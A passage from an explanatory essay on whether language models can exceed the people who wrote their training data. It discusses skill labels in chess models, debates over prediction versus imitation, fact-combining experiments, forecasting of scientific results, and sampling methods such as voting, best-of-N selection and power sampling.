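| After three wrong sums | 11% | 24% |
| After three right sums | 96% | 59% |
| Label for the careful writer | 100% | 60% |
| Careless writer's text removed | 100% | 60% |
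| All wrong answers removed | 75% | 100% |

Choosing between writers can raise accuracy only to 60 percent, because the careful writer also makes mistakes. A developer can raise it further by checking each answer and keeping only the correct ones, so that the model learns from a collection more accurate than anyone who contributed to it. The Codex researchers suggested something similar. They observed that most people find it very hard to write code without bugs, and proposed selecting good code with automated analysis instead of relying on people to write or label it.

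Filtering the training data may not remove every mistake that a model makes, though. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) compared bugs in real programs with their later fixes. The tested models' training data contained fewer of the bugs than of the fixes, but the models still tended to reproduce the bugs. The study only used bugs that had been found and fixed, and many of these resemble natural-looking code, so it may overstate how strongly models tend to produce bugs rather than fixes in general. Still, a model can make a common mistake by generalizing from other code, even if its developers have removed most examples of that mistake.

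Chess again gives the clearest test of skill labels, but the results are mixed. *ChessGPT* (2023) reports that stating a rating in the prompt barely changed the quality of its model's moves. The paper suggests the model may have learned one average way of playing for all ratings. So including labels in the training data does not guarantee that a model will use them.

Labels worked better in Allie, a chess model that Zhang, Jacob and colleagues describe in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024). They trained it on 91 million games, balanced across skill levels, with both players' ratings at the start of each game. Allie then played thousands of games against people online. When it sampled its moves at temperature 1 and received its opponent's rating as its own label, it performed at 1134 against players rated around 1100, but at only 2136 against players rated around 2500. Greedy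 decoding with a 2500 label raised the latter figure to 2260, still well below the label.

The training games included players at that level, so the shortfall comes from an imperfect fit rather than a lack of examples. When Allie searched through possible future moves, it reached 2528 against the same group. Strong players look ahead before they move, and a model that picks its move directly may be unable to match the moves they find that way, even when the label specifies a strong player.

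### Asking for a writer better than any in the data

If a user asks for a more accurate writer than any in the training text, the model has to extrapolate, and the result depends on its inductive bias. Suppose every answer in the training text is labeled with its writer's accuracy, either 20 or 60 percent, and a user asks for 80. One model might continue the trend and be right 80 percent of the time, another might treat every high number as 60, and a third might produce nonsense. All three can have the same training loss because the label 80 never appears in the training text.

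Allie's labels make it easy to request a 3500-rated player. Each label is a mixture of two learned tokens, a weak one for a rating of 500 and a strong one for 3000. A 2500 label is 20 percent weak and 80 percent strong. A 3500 label would be 120 percent strong and minus 20 percent weak, which can be calculated but is outside the range the researchers designed the labels to cover. Allie already fell about 360 points short at 2500, so there is little reason to expect a 3500 label to produce a player of that strength.

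Changing a model's internal state directly has a similar limit. Karvonen found that adding too much of the difference between a chess model's internal states for strong and weak players made it produce illegal moves and random characters. The addition stopped improving play once the internal state was too far from those that occur in real games.

A user can ask a model for a proof by a mathematician greater than any who has ever lived. Most existing text in which such a person speaks is fiction, so a good prediction may be what a novelist would have the character say, which has to sound brilliant but need not be correct.

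Cunningham suggests prompting for a record of an observation instead of asking for a better writer. The natural continuation of "where will Venus be on June the 16th?" is a person's answer, which depends on what people believe. The natural continuation of "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be" is a recorded observation, which depends on where the planet actually was. If a model had picked up a pattern in past observations that no astronomer had noticed, the second prompt might reveal it when the first did not. The example is hypothetical, and in 2023 Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model outperforming people in this way.

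## Answers that no single writer could have given

Majority voting and context help a model choose among answers that people have written down, so they don't help when the right answer isn't in the training data. To produce such an answer, the model needs an ability that the writers of that data lacked. Cross-entropy loss rewards such abilities, and a few experiments suggest that models acquire some of them. But a model can have an ability and not use it in its answers.

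### Why predicting can be harder than writing

A web page might list products of two prime numbers with their factors, such as "8,633 = 89 × 97". The author only had to pick pairs of primes and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to predict its factors, which is harder. If the list draws its primes at random from the 25 below 100, a model that ignores the product has an average loss of 4.6 bits on the first prime. A model that can factor has a loss of about 1 bit, because only the order of the two primes is uncertain. So the loss rewards factoring, which the author of the list never had to do.

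Yudkowsky uses a list like this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, and accepts that no GPT will predict it correctly for large primes. He also gives the example of a list of hashes, each followed by the original text. A hash function turns a text into a short string of characters that is practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can make such a list by choosing some texts and computing their hashes, but predicting the texts in somebody else's list would mean breaking the function.

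Ordinary writing contains milder cases. Researchers writing a paper's results section only have to report what they measured, but a model has to predict the measurements from the description of the experiment. AGI Friday gives the example of doctors recording cases of a new disease they don't understand. They write that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. A model could predict the fever reliably only if it had worked out something about the disease.

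*Aren’t AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, follows one such prediction through training. A medical report describes a confused, trembling patient and then gives the level of ammonia in the blood, which the doctor read from a test result but the model has to predict. The model assigns 70 percent to "elevated" and 20 percent to "normal", and the word in the report is "normal". The loss is 2.3 bits, compared with 0.5 if the word had been "elevated", so the training software adjusts the model slightly to make "normal" more likely.

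Even mistakes can be hard to predict. Suppose one writer always carries 1 when a sum calls for carrying 2. They get 58 for 17 × 4 instead of 68, and therefore 398 for 17 × 24. Without context, the faithful predictor gives 398 a probability of 25 percent, for a loss of 2 bits. A model that inferred the habit from the writer's earlier sums could give 398 nearly 100 percent and reduce that loss almost to zero. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who plays an error-prone character. She can correctly guess the character's mistakes without being equally error-prone.

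These cases all support the claim that the loss keeps falling as a model becomes better than people at predicting what comes next in a text. They don't show that training will produce such a model. Training can reward a model for factoring large numbers without the model ever learning how. The cases also don't show that the ability would appear in the model's output, since the actress still writes 398.

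### What the critics dispute

Few critics of Yudkowsky's post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argue that human ability limits what a text predictor can do. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit agrees in a comment that predicting internet text has no such limit, but he objects to Yudkowsky's conclusion that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". He argues that human brains also make predictions, such as what the eyes will see next. Doing that perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly, and neither people nor GPTs come close. Kulveit therefore calls the comparison of the two tasks a type error, and thinks we should compare the two systems' data, architecture and computing power. He adds that a strong incentive to do something reveals little about the ability to do it, since many people would like to predict winning lottery numbers but can't.

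Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that "being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task". The post answered people who think that a model trained to imitate humans has no reason to learn anything humans can't do. Kulveit agreed that those people are wrong but considered the post's argument invalid. A commenter on the post later observed that practically every task is harder than "being a human" in this sense, including chess and calculating the digits of pi, and Yudkowsky confirmed that this was his intended reading. Read that way, the claim is true and refutes the ceiling argument, but it doesn't establish how far above human level a real model will get.

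Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, illustrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players see their opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that plays at random wins a third of the time. If a trained program also wins a third of its games, we learn nothing interesting about the program from the difficulty of perfect play.

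A skeptic in the LessWrong comments goes further and sees no reason to think that current architectures, at any realistic size and with any realistic amount of text, could become such good predictors. The book's website concedes that nobody knows whether language models will learn enough to automate science, and claims only that training on human text is no fundamental barrier.

Kulveit also doubts that predicting mistakes takes much extra ability. No model can predict random slips, and the simplest way to predict a systematic mistake is often to copy the process behind it. For example, a model could learn to carry 1 instead of 2 without learning the correct method. That seems right for a single writer, but the training text also contains careful writers. To predict both the careful writers and the mistaken ones, a model has to learn the correct method as well as the faulty one, and work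 out which applies.

### How well people predict text

In the guessing game run by Shlegeris and colleagues, GPT-3 was right nearly twice as often as people, and practice didn't help the players much. Seven of them made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and their accuracy stayed close to the average, between 26 and 32 percent. In an earlier experiment the researchers cite, which used a podcast transcript, a group of 50 people reached 28 percent and GPT-2 reached 36 percent.

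The loss measures more than the ability to name the most likely token, so Shlegeris and colleagues also tried to estimate people's perplexity. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, but people can judge how likely one token is relative to another. A token's probability is 1 divided by the sum of all tokens' probabilities relative to it, including its own, which is 1. For 17 × 24, the wrong answers 398, 418 and 428 are 0.625, 0.5 and 0.375 times as likely as the correct answer, 408. Adding 1 for 408 itself makes the sum 2.5, so the probability of 408 is 1/2.5, or 40 percent.

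In this second game, 54 people saw passages of up to 120 tokens and two candidates for the next token. One was the actual next token and the other came from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. The players estimated the probability that a given candidate was real by choosing one of eleven values from 1 to 99 percent. The researchers estimated from 1,640 comparisons that people had a higher perplexity than GPT-2 small, meaning they predicted worse.

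This result is less certain than the first. The estimate covers only 120 passages and assumes that everyone shares the same probabilities. Some players found the scoring hard to understand. People are bad at putting precise numbers on their beliefs, and log loss penalizes that severely, so part of the gap may reflect poor calibration more than poor knowledge of language. Shlegeris and colleagues think that some people might beat models of this size with enough practice, but that even the best would probably lose to much larger ones.

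People nevertheless write far better than GPT-2. Some of what makes a good predictor, such as knowing how often an obscure surname occurs, has nothing to do with writing well. The loss also counts every token equally. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post gives the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". People care whether the model continues with "Kenya", but predicting "rainy" and "capital" counts just as much toward the loss. A model can therefore predict the average token better than people do, yet do worse on the few tokens that determine whether an answer is correct or a story is coherent.

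### Combining facts from different writers

Suppose nobody has ever worked out 17 × 24. One writer knows that 17 × 20 is 340, and another knows that 17 × 4 is 68. Anyone who has read both and can add will get 408. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* calls this skill generalization. It differs from relying on the right specialist, because no specialist knows the answer.

The paper tests this with questions that need two facts, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film received. The researchers divided their collection of about 54,500 invented facts into 5,000 clusters. Each simulated writer knew one cluster perfectly and wrote only about that. The two facts in each test question came from different clusters, so no writer knew both who wrote the film and which award that person received. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on six million paragraphs of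 single facts, plus 80,000 statements that each combined two facts from the same cluster, so that the model could learn the form of the question.

| Method | Correct answers to questions that no writer could answer |
|---|---|
| Guessing from word statistics | 20% |
| Standard training | 34% |
| Single facts phrased in varied ways | 37% |
| Model writes out the middle step | over 60% |

The guess in the top row is the most common answer of the right type, such as the award that appears most often. The comparison is needed because every writer is missing one of the two facts, so a model could outscore all of them with lucky guesses. The model scored 34 percent, which is better than guessing, but not by much. If it guessed whenever it failed to combine the facts, it combined them on only about 18 percent of the questions. It answered questions about the single facts almost perfectly, so it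 didn't lack the knowledge.

The paper assumes that training favors simple solutions, and uses this to explain why a model might combine facts at all. A model could memorize each two-fact statement separately, which takes one entry per statement. Or it could store the single facts and a rule for chaining them, which takes one entry per fact plus a fixed number of entries for the rule. Chaining is simpler once the two-fact statements outnumber the single facts by more than that fixed number. It also works for combinations that never appeared in training.

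In the experiment, the 80,000 statements outnumbered the 54,500 facts by 25,500. A model that always learned the simpler solution should have chained facts nearly every time, unless the rule for doing so was very complex. Instead, accuracy rose gradually as the researchers added two-fact statements and reached only 34 percent. Real training seems to favor simple solutions much less strictly than the theory assumes. Larger models did little better in preliminary tests, and each writer's limited knowledge restricts the supply of two-fact statements.

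Having another model rewrite the paragraphs of single facts in different styles helped a little, and may have done so by discouraging memorization of the exact wording. Rewriting the two-fact statements made no difference.

Writing out the middle step, so that the model named the screenwriter first and then the award, helped far more. Some writer could answer each of those questions, so the model only had to draw on the right specialist twice. It seems much easier for a model to combine knowledge in writing than within a single prediction. This favors models that reason at length before they answer, although the simulated facts are far simpler than real expertise. AGI Friday mentions that an AI solved the unit distance problem, from research mathematics, by applying an idea from a different subfield, though such systems also have training that goes beyond prediction.

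### Interpolation and better assumptions

Cunningham calls a similar mechanism interpolation and demonstrates it with a small linear model. His numbers could come from two farmers. The first sees that a field with both fertilizer and irrigation yields 10 tons and one with only irrigation yields 6, so fertilizer adds 4 tons. The second sees the same 10-ton field and one with only fertilizer, which yields 7, so irrigation adds 3 tons. Neither farmer can tell what a field without fertilizer or irrigation would yield, but a model trained on both farmers' records can subtract both effects and predict 10 − 4 − 3 = 3 tons.

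The prediction assumes that the effects of water and fertilizer add together. If fertilizer did nothing without water, the field with neither would yield 7 tons, the same as the field with only fertilizer, and the model would be badly wrong. The prediction also depends on what the farmers publish. Cunningham conjectures that if each farmer also published guesses about every kind of field, the model would learn something like the average of their beliefs and do worse than the farmers even on the fields they had seen.

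Cunningham's examples from real language models are suggestive at best. GPT-3 answered questions in Catalan fairly well, although Catalan made up only about 0.02 percent of its training text. Cunningham infers that it could give answers in Catalan that no Catalan speaker knew. But most Catalan speakers also read Spanish, so many of them could have known those answers. Translating between two languages when no living person knows both would be a cleaner test, but Cunningham didn't know of anyone who had tried it. He also says that arguably nobody can write Shakespearean sonnets about particular television episodes, but a good parodist probably could, though more slowly than a model.

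A model might also outperform the people who wrote its training text by making better assumptions about the same data, which Cunningham calls having better priors. Suppose a quantity rises and falls in a regular cycle, and people estimate each unknown value from the nearest known one. A program more likely to look for cycles could find the pattern in their records. There is good evidence that something like this can happen outside language models. Cunningham cites research going back to the 1950s in which simple linear formulas beat experts at clinical judgments based on a few measurements. Those formulas were fitted to outcomes, though, whereas a language model learns from what people wrote about outcomes, so better assumptions will help it only if the text contains enough honest records of what happened.

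### Predicting the results of experiments

Research papers are full of such records, so experiments that a model hasn't seen are a natural test. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took 200 summaries of studies published in 2023 and made a false version of each by changing the result, for instance from "increases" to "decreases", while keeping the background and methods the same. 171 neuroscience experts tried to pick the real summary from each pair. For the models, the researchers computed perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is given the model's predictions, and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice.

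The models averaged 81.4 percent correct and the experts 63.4 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. Experts who rated themselves in the top fifth for knowledge of the topic reached only 66.2 percent. Memorization is an unlikely explanation, because a small model that Luo and colleagues trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, without any of the test items, also beat the experts.

When the models saw only the sentences with the changed results, their accuracy fell sharply, so they must have relied heavily on the rest of the summary and not only on signs of editing. But scientists write a summary after they know the result, and they usually choose the opening sentences to lead up to it. The experts had the same hints, but the models may have been better at picking them up. These hints would not be available before an experiment, so the test probably overstates how well models could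 forecast new research.

The models' strengths also differed from the experts'. Summaries that were difficult for one model tended to be difficult for other models, with a correlation of 0.75, but the correlation between models and people was only 0.15. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text written backward also excelled at this test, so what the models learned need not resemble the way scientists read.

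Models did less well in later tests in other fields. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) collected 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Some required a number or an explanation instead of a choice between options. The 15 models got between 14 and 26 percent right, and human experts got about 20 percent. The best models did slightly better than the experts, but neither group was reliable enough to plan research with. The models' accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points when they were given background information chosen by experts, but often fell when they wrote their own.

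*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the newest test, gives models much more help, letting agents search the web, write code and run simulations for up to eight hours. Each agent had to rank a set of experiments by outcome, such as 13 chemical reactions by how much product they would produce. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0. Across 100 tasks based on published papers, the thirteen agent configurations scored between 0.227 and 0.478. The researchers chose many of these tasks partly for their difficulty, judged by GPT-6 Astra's scores, so the results may understate how well agents would do on typical experiments.

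Twelve of the thirteen configurations did significantly better than chance on another 16 tasks, which came from unpublished laboratory work. This is stronger evidence of real forecasting than the neuroscience test, because the agents could not have found or memorized the results and the researchers described the tasks in a neutral style. But the scores compare the agents with measurements, not with human scientists, so we can't tell from them whether the agents surpassed the people they learned from. The agents also had further training after text prediction, so it is hard to say where their ability came from.

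The agents made similar errors, and their rankings correlated much more strongly with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). Tu and colleagues found that the agents relied on the same rules of thumb, such as expecting a result to keep rising as some property increases. A vote among agents would remove little of this shared error, just as a vote among writers doesn't correct a mistake that most of them make. GPT-6 Astra scored no higher at its highest effort setting than at its medium one, though it typically took 4.8 times as long.

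### When the ability does not reach the answer

Even a model that has learned to multiply should answer 398 for 17 × 24, instead of 408, when it continues the worksheet of the writer who always carries 1. Later training reduces this problem by making an assistant answer as a helpful expert would, but that expert's ability is still roughly human.

In the neuroscience test, models with extra training for conversation did worse than their base models. Luo and colleagues suspect that this training interferes with scientific prediction. They also warn that asking a model for its judgment in words can give less reliable results than reading its probabilities directly.

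Confidence may show the same difference. Luo and colleagues measured a model's confidence by the difference in perplexity between the two summaries, and more confident choices were more often correct. Sehwag and colleagues asked their models to state how confident they were, and accuracy stayed around 20 percent regardless of the stated confidence. Human experts in the same study were right about 5 percent of the time on results they considered unpredictable and about 80 percent of the time on those they considered predictable. The two studies used different models and questions, so they aren't directly comparable, but a model's probabilities could plausibly contain information that its stated confidence does not.

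*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could predict which of two AI research ideas would work better in tests. Ordinary versions of o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than guessing, even with a program that looked up relevant papers. The paper takes this as a sign that much depends on drawing out a model's abilities properly. But chance-level scores alone are equally consistent with the models having no relevant ability.

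Christiano describes two ways to get a forecast from a text predictor. A user can ask it to continue a news story, or to continue someone's written reasoning about what will happen. The continued story can draw on patterns that nobody has put into words. The continued reasoning copies people's useful steps, and Christiano expected it to be more valuable for most work. If the reasoning gives better forecasts, much of the model's useful ability comes from imitating human thought, and it may be harder for the model to get far beyond the people it imitates. The two-fact experiment fits his expectation, since writing out a human-like middle step nearly doubled the model's accuracy.

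The same problem arises in chess. A commenter called titotal argues that even a very advanced GPT trained only on human games would learn to model how someone like Magnus Carlsen plays, and would lose badly to the chess program Stockfish. Tom Shlomi replies that texts often give the outcome before the events that led to it. If game records named the winner first, a user could start a record with "white wins" and let the model supply white's moves.

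Probability theory shows what this would achieve with a perfect predictor. The chance of each move, given that white wins, is proportional to how often people play the move times how often they win after playing it:

P(move | white wins) ∝ P(move) × P(white wins | move)

Suppose 80 percent of players choose a move that wins 40 percent of the time, and 20 percent choose one that wins 60 percent of the time. Multiplying each move's share by its win rate gives 0.32 and 0.12, so the better move's share rises from 20 percent to 27 percent of the total. The gain is modest, but a blunder that almost always loses would nearly disappear. Over a whole game, these gains could raise the level of play well above the average in the data. Shlomi thinks a good enough predictor could become superhuman this way. titotal accepts that it might eventually beat the best human, but thinks this method is very inefficient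 compared with building a program to win.

Cunningham's Venus example combines these difficulties. A model asked where Venus will be answers with the astronomers' theory, but it could make a better prediction when completing an unfinished observation record. Even if the model had picked up a cycle in the records that astronomers didn't know about, it should answer a question about such a cycle as a scientist would, by saying that none is known. But a user could have the model complete a thousand observation records for future dates, then plot the positions and look for the cycle.

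## Drawing many answers and keeping the best

At temperature 1, a faithful model answers 17 × 24 correctly 40 percent of the time. If a user asks it four times, at least one answer is right 87 percent of the time, and the user can find it with a calculator. Selection like this can lift output well above the average of the training data without changing the model, as long as the model sometimes produces good answers and there is a way to identify them.

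### How the odds grow with more draws

Let p be the chance that a single draw is correct. Each draw fails with probability 1 − p, and the draws are independent, so all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one is correct is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

With four draws for 17 × 24, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.87. Averaging this chance over a set of problems gives pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For 17 × 24, two draws already give 64 percent, slightly more than the careful writer's 60. The comparison is unfair to the writer, who would reach 84 percent with two independent attempts and the same calculator. But a model, unlike a person, can easily make thousands of attempts.

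If p is zero, the formula gives zero for every k. A model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so p is rarely exactly zero unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens. But p can still be too small to matter. If p is one in a million, a thousand draws have only about a 0.1 percent chance of including a good answer. Qu (2026) points out in *Primitives and Paths* that no finite number of samples can distinguish a tiny probability from zero. The model's coverage, meaning how much probability it gives to good answers, limits what selection can achieve.

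Putting an average p into the formula can greatly overstate how many questions repeated draws will solve. If a model is right 80 percent of the time on half the questions and never on the rest, its average is 40 percent, but four draws solve only half the questions. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved competition math problems 27 percent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, that would imply 96 percent solved after ten tries. The solve rates for individual problems implied only 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

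A high pass@k can also come from luck. Someone guessing at random on a four-choice question has a 99 percent chance of picking the right answer at least once in 16 tries. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that models often reached correct final answers through wrong reasoning, and that drawing more samples did not remove the problem.

### Voting on final answers

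Most questions don't come with an answer key, but a method called self-consistency can choose an answer without one. The model works through a question many times, and the software returns the most common final answer. This needs no checker, but the final answers must be short enough to compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

Greedy decoding also picks the most likely option, but one token at a time. In the earlier example it produced "About 400", whereas a vote on complete answers returns "408", the most common one. The vote also combines samples that reach the same answer in different ways. One sample might add 17 × 20 and 17 × 4, another might subtract 3 × 24 from 20 × 24, and both would count as votes for 408.

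According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), taking the most common of 40 sampled answers raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, an early large model, from 56.5 to 74.4 percent on grade-school word problems. The guide adds that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples, but this is true only for problems where the model gives the right answer more often than any other.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested voting on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. With 64 samples per question, accuracy rose from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama-3-8B. Voting lowered accuracy on 57 percent of the questions for Qwen and 66 percent for Llama, but the average still rose because the gains, though fewer, were larger. A large vote, like greedy decoding, lowers accuracy wherever a wrong answer is the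 most common one.

Strong agreement was also an unreliable sign of a correct answer. On the questions where each model's samples agreed most, Qwen's top answer was right only 52.5 percent of the time and Llama's only 28.6 percent. Both models are small and lacked the training in long reasoning that current models get, so the percentages may not apply to larger or more recent models.

It is also hard to correct a wrong majority vote. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) notes that extra reasoning or a second model can correct a wrong winner, but can also replace a right one with a wrong answer. Borrowing answers from another model sometimes helped a weaker model, but the tests didn't show that this was better than using the more accurate model alone.

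### Letting another model choose

Sampled programs and essays rarely match word for word, so choosing the most common output seldom works for them. Best-of-N sampling instead uses a scoring model to grade N complete outputs and keeps the one with the highest score.

In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 attempt each task in Terminal-Bench V2, where an agent works on a computer by typing commands, five times. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the attempts on a 20-point scale, and the software averaged the points on the scale, weighting each by the probability Gemini gave it. Taking only the most probable score would have discarded information, and ordinary judges that do this produced ties in 27 percent of comparisons.

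Choosing this way raised the success rate from 83.1 to 86.5 percent, while perfect selection from the same attempts would have reached 92.1. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the scorer chose among one attempt each from three different models. The models averaged 76.1 percent, and the best scored 76.8. Selection raised the rate to 78.2, while perfect selection would have reached 84.4. Across the two tests, the scorer achieved between a quarter and two fifths of the possible gain over the average.

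A scorer can also choose at every step of a task, which is useful when an agent works on a user's machine and can't attempt the whole task several times. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had one model propose four or eight actions at each step and a stronger model pick one. Success on a later version of Terminal-Bench rose from 47.5 to as much as 55.2 percent for Qwen3.6-35B, and from 73.3 to as much as 77.9 percent for the larger K2-Horizon. The agents took 40 to 50 percent fewer steps but used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens in total. Because the selecting model was stronger, some of the gain probably came from its own knowledge of how to do the tasks.

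Keeping the best of many answers depends on how well the scorer can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 17 × 24 correctly 40 percent of the time, and a checker passes every correct answer but also 20 percent of the wrong ones. Each draw has a 40 percent chance of giving a correct answer that passes and a 12 percent chance of giving a wrong one that passes. An answer that passes is therefore right 40/52, or 77 percent, of the time, no matter how many draws the user makes. On a question that the model gets right 1 percent of the time, only 5 percent of the answers that passed the same checker would be right. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes this ceiling and reports that when wrong answers are penalized, the best number of attempts is often below ten.

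Picking the highest-scoring answer can be worse. Suppose the correct answer is 408, but a scorer ranks 428 first, 408 second and the other answers below them. A few draws help, because 408 scores higher than 398 and 418. With many draws, 428 is almost always among the answers and gets picked.

| Draws | Perfect checker | Vote | Checker that passes 20% of wrong answers | Scorer that ranks 428 first |
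|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 87% | 48% | 73% | 48% |
| 16 | over 99% | 69% | 77% | 7% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 77% | 0% |

The figures show how often the process ends with the right answer. The vote breaks ties at random, and the imperfect checker picks at random when several answers pass.

Real scorers show milder versions of this problem. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that when robot-control models had more candidate actions to choose from, selection increasingly favored actions with overly optimistic scores. Choosing at random among several high scorers helped only modestly. In *AgentV-RL* (2026), extra samples helped only when a model trained as a verifier chose among them. An ordinary Qwen2.5-7B model selecting from 32, 64 and 128 solutions to competition math problems got 53.0,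 50.4 and 51.0 percent right, while a smaller model trained as a verifier got 73.8, 76.2 and 79.0 percent.

Adding judges does not necessarily help, because they tend to accept the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of math problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges.

### Sharpening whole answers

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) introduces power sampling, which favors complete texts to which the model assigns high probability, without using a checker or a vote. The method raises the probability of each whole text to a power, usually 4, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Low temperature does the same to one token at a time, which can give quite different answers.

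Suppose again that 40 percent of writers answer "408", 30 percent "About 400", 20 percent "About 420" and 10 percent "About 390". Sampling at temperature 0.25 raises the probability of each possible next token to the fourth power. The first token then has a weight of 0.4⁴ for "408" and 0.6⁴ for "About", so "408" comes up only 16 percent of the time. Raising the probabilities of the four complete answers to the fourth power instead makes "408" come up 72 percent of the time.

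No computer can add up the powers for every possible text, but the software can compare two texts without that total because it cancels out of their ratio. The software writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far, and rewrites everything from there to the end of the block. It keeps the new version with a probability that depends on the comparison. It repeats the rewriting step ten times before moving to the next block.

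On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, power sampling raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6 to 74.8 percent, close to the 78.5 percent of a version trained with reinforcement learning. Power sampling used about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Lowering the temperature alone reached 69.0 percent with almost no extra computation, so most of the gain didn't require the new method. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version of power sampling that runs 7 to 40 times faster with comparable accuracy.

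*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that practical versions of power sampling don't run long enough to sample from the sharpened distribution. With the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, one such version, Power-SMC, scored 70.6 percent on MATH500. A much simpler program, which wrote 16 answers in parallel and regularly kept the four most probable, scored 70.0 percent. In practice, power sampling therefore seems to be mostly best-of-N with the model's own probability as the score.

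That score is a poor guide on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that power sampling gained 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points over ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6 on MATH500, but made no consistent gain on problems from AIME, a harder contest. With power sampling, the share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 percent.

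Power sampling also combines badly with voting. Suppose a model has three routes to the answer 408, each with a probability of 20 percent, and one route to 398, with a probability of 40 percent. A vote over ordinary samples picks 408, because its routes total 60 percent. If power sampling raises each route's probability to the fourth power and rescales the results, 398 has 84 percent and wins the vote. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that switching to power sampling before a vote lowered scores in seven of nine tests, by up to 18.5 points. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, add up the probabilities of the routes to each answer before sharpening. In this example, 408 would then have 84 percent. They report better results than power sampling in mathematics and coding, in a small fraction of the computing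 time.

### Why judging is often easier than producing

Best-of-N is useful only when recognizing a good answer is easier than writing one. This is often the case, because producing an answer requires searching through many possibilities, while judging it requires only one check. For example, finding the factors of 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633 by multiplying.

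A check can even reject wrong answers to 17 × 24 without doing the multiplication. When divided by 9, 17 leaves a remainder of 8 and 24 leaves 6. The product of those remainders, 48, leaves 3, so the right answer must also leave 3. The right answer, 408, does, while 398, 418 and 428 leave 2, 4 and 5 and can be rejected. Some wrong answers, such as 417, also leave 3 and pass the check.

Recognizing a fact can also be easier than recalling it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models consistently learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. After further training on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer but confirmed both the old and the new one as correct, so they would be unreliable judges of anything that has changed.

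*Hard2Verify* (2025) found that on difficult math competition problems, models judged the steps of their own solutions correctly more often than they wrote correct steps. The difference is meaningful because a judge that approved every step would be right only as often as the steps were. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives a clearer example, in which models learned to recognize routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, without learning to produce them.

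Judging an answer can be harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that when many answers are acceptable, a writer needs only one of them, while a judge has to handle every borderline case. Similarly, it is easy to multiply two large primes, but checking whether a given 600-digit number is the product of two large primes could require factoring it. A judge may also share the writer's misconception. A model that always carries 1 when it should carry 2 will probably approve an answer containing the same mistake.

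Stories and essays have no exact check. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that judging is easier than writing by an even wider margin for them, because a writer must find something both good and new, but that an approximate judge can improve quality only on average. Gwern's complaint about bland assistants suggests that a judge with conventional taste could discard the unusual stories that make a large batch worth drawing.

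### Coverage as a better guide than the training loss

A model with a lower cross-entropy loss can do worse when many answers are drawn and the best is kept. Suppose 10 percent of written solutions to a hard problem are right. One model gives the right answer 10 percent of the time but predicts the solutions' wording poorly, which adds 2 bits per solution to its loss. Another predicts the wording perfectly but gives the right answer a probability of one in a million, which adds only about 1.5 bits per solution on average. The second model has the lower loss, but with 100 draws and a perfect checker, it succeeds about once in 10,000 tries, while the first succeeds almost every time.

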